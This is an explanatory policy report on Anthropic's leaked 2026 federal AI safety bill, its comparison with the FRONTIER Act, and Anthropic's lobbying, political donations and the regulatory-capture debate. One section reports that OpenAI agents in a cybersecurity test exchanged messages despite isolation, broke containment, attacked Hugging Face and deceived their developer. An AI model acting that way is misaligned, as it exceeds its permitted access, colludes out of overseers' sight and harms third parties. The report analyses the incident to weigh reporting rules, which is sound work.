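Politico cited three people who knew about the company's efforts, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the framework. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he said one reason was that newer ideas, such as Amodei's September proposals for pacing AI development, were not ready to be written into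 law.

### What the draft would do

Developers would have to test their models, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that a company spokesperson told AFP developers would also need a "robust security program".

Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

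To stop a model, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, Business Today reported. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the draft bill, Commerce apparently could not petition the court solely because a model could guide a novice through making nerve gas.

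The draft barred every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. But in June the government's use of export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, so the draft would need to make clear whether the bar covered orders with that effect.

The draft would override state laws on three subjects: public disclosure of frontier risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These subjects make up most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and Anthropic lists all three among the laws it has advocated or formally endorsed. The draft would also block future state laws on these subjects, so it would probably have displaced the four-monthly evaluations that Anthropic backed in Massachusetts in September. States could still regulate child safety and civil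 rights.

### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July. That bill grew out of their June discussion draft but preempts fewer kinds of state law. Its preemption clause has no expiry date, whereas the discussion draft's would have lasted three years.

The act's duties increase with a developer's size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. If it also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, it must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows the framework. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its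 safeguards are adequate.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

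| Subject | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator standards | Independence required; licensing and ratings suggested | Commerce licenses the verifiers of the largest developers and can revoke licences | Registration, with evaluators certifying themselves |
| Rulemaking | Agency reviews coverage every year and may update guidance | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them every year | Almost none |
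| Model blocking | Several options, including court orders and temporary agency orders | Commerce issues the order, and courts review it later | Commerce must persuade a federal judge first |
| Preemption | Only after a strong federal law, and only for functions it expressly takes over | New duties on developers in disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting | The same three subjects, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
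| Security | Programme covering model weights, training systems and insider threats, with regular tests | Safety framework must explain how the developer protects its weights | A separate security programme |
| Internal use | Risk reports include substantially riskier internal models | Risk summaries every three months; Commerce can suspend internal use | A court can suspend internal use |

The two bills have more in common than some of the criticism suggested. Like the October draft, the FRONTIER Act lets developers pay their annual auditors, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings, and gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the evaluator identifies the danger. Under the October draft, as CNA described it, they would begin only when the assessment was complete, so an evaluator that found a danger halfway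 through could wait to report it.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still impose export controls for other reasons.

Cimino presented the power to halt internal use as a response to the summer's incidents, and Mowshowitz welcomed it as filling a "huge hole in previous rules". The power went beyond Anthropic's June framework, but the FRONTIER Act already contained it in July. Anthropic's draft was stronger in other areas, including whistleblower protections, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) praised the draft's provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

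### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had been exchanging messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. The attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

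Mowshowitz wrote that such an incident "would not trigger anything" under the draft's thresholds, although any reasonable person would want it reported. Cimino said the draft required a report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which closely matches what happened.

Cimino is more likely to be right about reporting. Even Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, acknowledged that it dealt with containment failures. Mowshowitz had said in his first post on the leak that he had not yet had time to read the bill. His complaint fits the June framework better, since Anthropic proposed there to require reports of a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Even under the framework, OpenAI might have had to report that the agents deceived it, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

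The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if it causes no harm. The bill does not define the phrase, but agents that leave a test and attack another company fit its ordinary meaning. The developer must report within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July. Under the 15-day deadline in Anthropic's framework, it would have been due on 4 August.

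The lack of casualties would not by itself have ruled out blocking, because the test in both bills is what a model might do next. Commerce could have argued that agents able to break into one company might soon cause a much larger disaster. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that such a disaster was imminent. The judge would probably have ruled against Commerce, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it traced the attack to them.

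Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have issued a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, perhaps allowing OpenAI to keep using the model only with specified safeguards. But he too would have needed to identify a present or impending catastrophic risk. Commerce would more likely have demanded an extra assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, which the act lets it require of the largest developers after a critical safety incident.

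### Evaluators without licences

The October draft did not require a licence or set standards for evaluators, though Anthropic had suggested both in June.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called licensing the "bare minimum" for a credible system. In posts that Mowshowitz collected, Bullock predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. He added that Anthropic might trust itself to choose a good evaluator, but asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same.

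Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and spends four months testing a developer's models, while another charges $500,000 and reads the developer's documents for two weeks. If both could register, a developer in a hurry would have a strong incentive to hire the second. The ban on linking payment to the result would not help, because the second evaluator would be less likely to find problems even though its fee would be the same whatever it concluded.

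Cimino replied that Anthropic was still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators and would soon propose requirements for evaluators, based on its experience working with them. He also wanted to make clearer that states could regulate evaluator standards. His reply largely concedes the objection. The leaked version would probably have displaced Illinois's rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest without adding federal ones if Congress had passed it.

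Bullock thought Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It specified that developers must employ auditors on a continuing basis and gave auditors better access to information. However, he thought the access provision might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected most to the draft's combination of a weak federal blocking power with a ban on state action.

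To get an order, Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent an imminent catastrophe. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

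This omission could decide a close case. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model will enable an attack causing $100 billion in damage, and that suspending it for a month would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from leaving it available is $10 billion, so the suspension is worth the cost. But under the draft, a judge would have to consider the $1 billion and would have no explicit instruction to weigh it against the $10 billion. A judge who also required proof that the attack would probably happen would refuse to order the suspension.

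Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. He noted that even in workplace safety cases, a court can issue a temporary order without notice. Anthropic's June framework had included a similar idea, under which an agency could impose temporary measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

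Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying they came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. The figures match those in SB 53, but California uses them to define which risks developers must assess and disclose. A threshold that is reasonable for that purpose may be too high for deciding when a government can step in, particularly when the risk must also be imminent.

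Bullock partly defended the draft. He said it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the two powers he thought a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Someone who took safety seriously but did not trust the executive branch might therefore want to limit them.

This worry has some basis in the FRONTIER Act, which would let a hostile secretary suspend a company's main product for 45 days before a court could review the evidence. That is more than twice as long as the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June. Mowshowitz drew a harsher conclusion from the same history, which was that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

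The risk of abuse is a good reason to involve a judge early, but it does not justify telling the judge to consider only what one side stands to lose. It is a weaker reason to drop evaluator licensing, since Congress could write the licensing criteria into the statute. It also does not explain why the draft would take powers away from state courts, which the president does not control.

### State powers and future rules

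Calvin argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. As he read it, states could no longer enforce laws or court orders that suspended a model to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz reported that eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to stop further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place. The states might lose that case anyway, but Anthropic's draft could have prevented a state court from granting the order.

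Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York State Assembly, accused Anthropic of failing its own June test for preemption. He said the draft was weaker than the framework, and weaker than some state laws in its reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covered.

The texts support him on blocking. The framework's options would let an agency act when an evaluation was missing or inadequate, while the draft allowed blocking only for imminent catastrophes. Anthropic could reply that these were only options, but its test referred to the framework's "strongest measures", and the draft's measure was weaker.

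Cimino said that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that Congress should offer it only in exchange for a national policy stronger and broader than individual state laws. He pointed out that the draft preserved state liability and whistleblower laws and resolved ambiguities in the states' favour. He also admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could regulate evaluator standards and a developer's ability to shut down a model.

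He compared the approach to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But a federal commission licenses a nuclear reactor before it operates, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews high-risk devices before companies sell them. The draft would have displaced state rules without requiring any federal approval before a release.

Cimino's political argument was stronger. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI safety law that does not limit regulation, so a bill with no preemption might fail. However, Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had already sponsored a bill with similar preemption and stronger enforcement, so Anthropic was offering opponents of regulation better terms than one of their allies had accepted.

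Hashim's other main objection was that only Congress could strengthen the draft's rules, even though Anthropic expected AI to advance very quickly. Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could not fill the gap. In 2025 the company had itself wanted California regulators to be able to update SB 53's requirements. None of the four points in Cimino's reply dealt with rulemaking, but he said Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of frontier development.

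The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of this problem. Commerce can update the requirements for safety frameworks, but it can only raise the compute and money thresholds. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Commerce could not extend the law to them.

### The Senate talks and other rival bills

A separate Senate bill was already in trouble when the draft leaked. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that, under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing whether to give federal courts a role in blocking models and whether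 to bar some state laws.

This duty of care would have been broader than anything in Anthropic's draft, because the government could ask, before a catastrophe was imminent, whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. The duty resembled the standard in the final version of SB 1047. Using government auditors would also have avoided the problem of evaluators depending on a developer's fees.

Unnamed sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic helped to put the deal on hold. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed the report, Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their risks publicly and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power. The first demand would have strengthened the bill and the second would have weakened it. The company's own draft called for public reports and for a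 judge to decide each request to block a model. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

Members of Congress were also working on narrower or more drastic proposals, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported:

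- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to suspend their systems or shut them down.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have a federal standards agency develop ways to identify, monitor and control AI agents.
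- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, planned a permanent ban on developing or releasing "superintelligence", which they defined to include systems that match human cognitive abilities.

Mowshowitz feared Anthropic's draft would encourage a deal in the session between the November election and January, while Republicans still controlled Congress. Bullock also thought politics had shifted towards safety since July, and that new bills should therefore go further than the FRONTIER Act. On 5 November, after the election, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft.

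No revised text appears to have become public by early December, but Anthropic's position had by then moved well beyond the changes Cimino promised. The principles it endorsed on 30 November would make federal law a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. The leaked draft conflicts with those principles because it would stop states from going further on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November had already proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption to allow stricter state rules.

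The deal that Mowshowitz feared had not happened by early December. Crowell & Moring wrote in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that Congress might restrict AI chip exports before the end of the year, and discussed frontier safety as a matter for the next Congress. Cruz said he hoped the two parties could then find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

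Democrats have not settled which committee would write such a law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, but Cruz opposed taking the subject away from existing committees. Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel there. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats might get help from some Republicans but would face resistance from Trump. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new members take office in January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

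## Lobbying, political donations and the 2026 elections

When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, the company was spending about $2 million a quarter on federal lobbying. It had also given $40 million that year to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its chief executive and many employees had given their own money to candidates or to committees that support them. Different laws apply to each kind of payment, and some require much more disclosure than others.

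### What the public can learn

| Channel | Who pays | Main limit | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal lobbying | The company | None on spending | Each quarter: total spending, topics, lobbyists' names and the bodies they contacted |
| State lobbying | The company | None on spending | Depends on the state |
| Employee-funded PAC | Employees, voluntarily | $5,000 a year from each person | Donors above $200 and the candidates who receive money |
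| Super PAC | Individuals, companies and non-profits, but not federal contractors | No coordination with candidates | Donors above $200 and spending on elections |
| 501(c)(4) non-profit | Anyone | Elections cannot be its main activity | Usually not its donors |

A donor can combine the last two channels by giving to a 501(c)(4) that passes the money to a super PAC. The super PAC then reports the non-profit as its donor. Critics call this "dark money".

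Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed but do not show whether it supported or opposed them. Two companies on opposite sides of a bill could therefore file identical entries.

### Federal lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its spending has grown quickly since then.

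| Period | Anthropic's federal lobbying |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $3.13 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million |
| April–June 2026 | About $1.97 million |
| July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 80 percent more on lobbying than in all of 2025. The first two figures come from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, through Longterm Wiki. The 2025 figure is the sum of the quarterly filings that Legilist reproduces. The second-quarter figure is calculated from the half-year total of $3.53 million in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and the third-quarter figure comes from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

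The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives different totals from the table: $210,000 for 2023 and just over $5.1 million for 2023 to 2025. The three-year total is about $1 million higher than the table's, largely because the newspaper added the fees of outside lobbying firms to Anthropic's own reports. Companies with in-house lobbyists are supposed to include those fees in their own totals, so adding them counts the same money twice.

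Anthropic now spends more on lobbying than OpenAI but much less than the largest technology companies. The figures in the table come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | About $1.97 million |
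| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

OpenAI's spending rose to $1.53 million in the third quarter. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Meta and Google also lobby on subjects such as privacy, so their totals are a less accurate measure of spending on AI policy than Anthropic's. Meta spent about 100 times as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2023, but only about three times as much in the second quarter of 2026.

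Anthropic's lobbying spending first rose sharply during the fight over the federal moratorium, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $920,000 in the second. In May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the bill containing the moratorium, and that this had angered White House staff. But companies do not have to break down their lobbying spending by topic, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the increase went toward the moratorium.

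Much of Anthropic's later lobbying had little to do with safety rules for developers. In its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed military procurement, its designation as a supply chain risk, energy for data centres and funding for several federal agencies. The bills it named included the KIDS Act, on children's online safety; the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip exports; and a bill to create a commission on the future economy. It named no bill on frontier safety or preemption. Any lobbying on those subjects would have come under a general entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

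Infobae reported that by the third quarter the list also included the Kids Online Safety Act, President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay.

### Lobbyists and outside firms

Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists seven in-house lobbyists, three of them new. One of the new lobbyists was Anthony Cimino, who had worked for the House Financial Services Committee and later defended the leaked draft bill. Another was Benjamin Merkel, who had been legislative director for Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, and then President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Albergotti had described Merkel as one of Anthropic's Republican hires, which the filing contradicts. Mary Croghan, who joined earlier, had worked in Republican offices.

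The company also hires outside firms with ties to each party. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, Aquia Group and Continental Strategy, and about $250,000 to the Democratic-aligned firm Tower 19. Anthropic later hired a second Democratic firm, Avenue Solutions. Legis1 puts the total for outside firms lower, at $1.02 million since March 2023.

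Anthropic's lobbying operation is still small by industry standards. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and Meta had 86, according to Fortune (2026). Those counts probably include people at outside firms, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's seven.

### Lobbying in the states

These totals don't show what Anthropic spent on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Anthropic reports its federal spending under the federal lobbying law's definitions, which exclude contacts with state officials. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report quarterly, and lobbyists in New York report every two months. In Illinois, lobbyists mainly report spending on officials, such as meals and gifts, so it is harder to tell how much lobbying a company does there.

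The federal figures therefore leave out some of the work most relevant to Anthropic's positions on state bills. They would also exclude the poll Anthropic funded in Massachusetts in July 2026, because surveying voters about a state bill is not federal lobbying.

### The gifts to Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025. It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs for each party. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws.

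Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. Anthropic said the group's priorities included transparency for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The press assumed that the money would help elect candidates, as in Birnbaum's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

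Anthropic had barred Public First from using the money to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this only in April, when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that forbids government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors thought Anthropic's wealth was behind its election campaigns. Anthropic may have imposed the restriction as much because of the contractor law as on principle, since it had a Pentagon agreement when it decided to donate.

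Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June but had not made another gift by the end of that month, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It gave the second $20 million on 21 July. This time Anthropic (2026) stated in the announcement that neither gift could be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office. It described the framework as the core of what it wanted policymakers and candidates to adopt.

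Education can be hard to distinguish from electioneering. For example, Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement might not count as political activity under tax rules because it did not tell anyone how to vote. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

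Restricted money can also help a 501(c)(4) spend more of its other money on elections. Tax lawyers usually take the rule on main activities to mean that such a group must keep election spending below half of its total spending. Suppose other donors give a group $30 million without restrictions. With that money alone, it could spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company then adds $40 million for education only, total spending rises to $70 million, and the group can spend the entire $30 million on elections while staying below half. The effect is limited in practice because donors who want to influence elections can give directly to a super PAC, though they then lose their anonymity. By April, Public First Action had disclosed only one transfer to its super PACs, of $50,000.

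### Money from Amodei and employees

Anthropic's leaders and staff face no such restriction on their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in May, according to federal filings cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of what the network says it spent on the elections. Reports differ on how much his employees added.

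| Source of the money | Amount | Recipient | Can it support candidates? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $20 million in February and $20 million in July 2026 | Public First Action | No |
| Amodei | $1 million in May 2026 | Public First super PAC | Yes |
| Other Anthropic employees | About $1.2 million or $2.15 million | Public First super PAC | Yes |
| Anthropic employees | More than $880,000 by the end of March 2026 | Candidates' own campaigns | Yes |
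| AnthroPAC | $119,019 raised by May 2026 | Had not yet chosen candidates | Yes |

Reports differ on how much employees gave to the super PAC. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) gives the lower figure, citing a Bloomberg report that Amodei and five employees together gave just over $2.2 million. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, citing The Hill, reports $2.15 million in addition to Amodei's gift.

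AnthroPAC is Anthropic's employee-funded PAC. The company registered it on 3 April 2026 and plans to use it to give to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Anthropic employees' direct gifts to candidates may matter more than their size suggests. A person can give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, but the campaign controls the money and can use it to hire staff. A super PAC must spend separately and cannot coordinate its advertising with the campaign. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees, averaging more than $12,500 per donor. The two largest recipients were Alex Bores, with $186,000, and Scott Wiener, with more than $110,000. OpenAI employees had given campaigns just over $300,000.

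Anthropic said that its employees donate as private citizens. They do not all favour the same party. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Tom Brown, the co-founder who has represented the company at government events, has recently begun giving to Republican causes.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The candidates included Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him by February, when Public First's Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race. By the end, Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future about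 $8 million opposing him.

Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had therefore punished the author of a law it disliked without securing a win for an opponent of regulation. Public First had spent almost twice as much as its rival, but Bores still lost. The group's support may even have hurt him, since other candidates used it to accuse him of serving billionaires.

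The victory hurt Leading the Future. On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the industry's spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, dropped plans to give another $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

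### The November results

A syndicated report in NDTV Profit gives each network's record in the congressional elections, though two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 (59 percent) | 41 (85 percent) |
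| Prominent donors | Amodei and other AI safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |

The $63 million is Public First's own figure. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 races, well below the two networks' combined total of $117 million. The networks may have included advertising or other costs that they did not have to report as election spending.

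Public First's winners included two candidates who had written state AI laws. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent a California district. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, won Colorado's 8th District, a swing seat that a Republican had narrowly taken in 2024. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

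Leading the Future's largest general election spending was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

### Why win rates say little about influence

A group can have a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If it backs 40 candidates who each already have a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect 38 victories even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed both networks' filings shortly before the election and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7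 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

The national swing to the Democrats also affected the results. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, so each network's record depended partly on how many Republicans it had backed. The swing could explain Rutinel's win just as well as AI policy or Public First's money could.

Close primaries are better evidence because the candidates share a party. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, held off a challenger in March, backed by more than $1.6 million from a Public First super PAC. NDTV Profit calls her victory narrow, in which case the money could have been decisive, but Miller and colleagues say she "sailed to" victory. The Bores race shows that even a much larger sum may not be enough.

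Winning candidates also may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails.

A network can still have influence that its win rate doesn't measure. Legislators who watched Bores lose may avoid sponsoring a similar law. Access to a few members may also be enough to stop a bill, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election. For now, though, public opinion is against the group. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress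 to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

### The objection to corporate money

The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance laws, objects to the spending regardless of the policy it supports. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the group counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, and names Anthropic among the donors. It argues that a few very rich people and companies help decide who can run for office and what legislators hear once in office, drowning out everyone else's views. It wants better disclosure, stricter rules against coordination, and ultimately an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending.

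The report describes these gifts as an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates, which is wrong about Anthropic's $40 million. The objection does not depend on this error, because a company with billions of dollars can pay to make its preferred policies more prominent whether or not an advertisement mentions an election. Few academics or citizens' groups can do the same.

Anthropic said it was spending because "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards, few groups were organising on the other side, and it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It also said the policies would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. By July it was also saying that Public First Action could make the debate more prominent at a time when models were improving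 quickly.

The point about opponents is the strongest of these. If only industry opponents of regulation spend money, a legislator who sponsors a safety bill faces attacks with little help, even if most voters agree with the bill. Leading the Future's early spending against Bores shows that the threat was real. However, the same argument justifies the other side in increasing its own spending next. The poll also weakens the case for spending more on public education, because most Americans already wanted more regulation.

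Anthropic could easily have reduced the concern about secrecy. It announced both gifts itself, which the law on 501(c)(4) groups did not require, but for two months it let the public believe that the first gift would pay for election campaigns. It could still ask Public First Action to publish how it spends the $40 million, including which advertisements it funds.

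## Whether the advocacy is regulatory capture

Whether David Sacks is right to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture depends on the definition. Scholars define the term in several ways, and some definitions require more evidence than others.

### What counts as capture

Most accounts of regulatory capture start with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the benefit of the regulated industry. He expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out new competitors. He thought a cash subsidy was usually worth less to an industry, because new firms would enter and share it. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*,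 point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They call regulation captured only if the regulated industry has repeatedly and deliberately turned it away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide:

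- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift.

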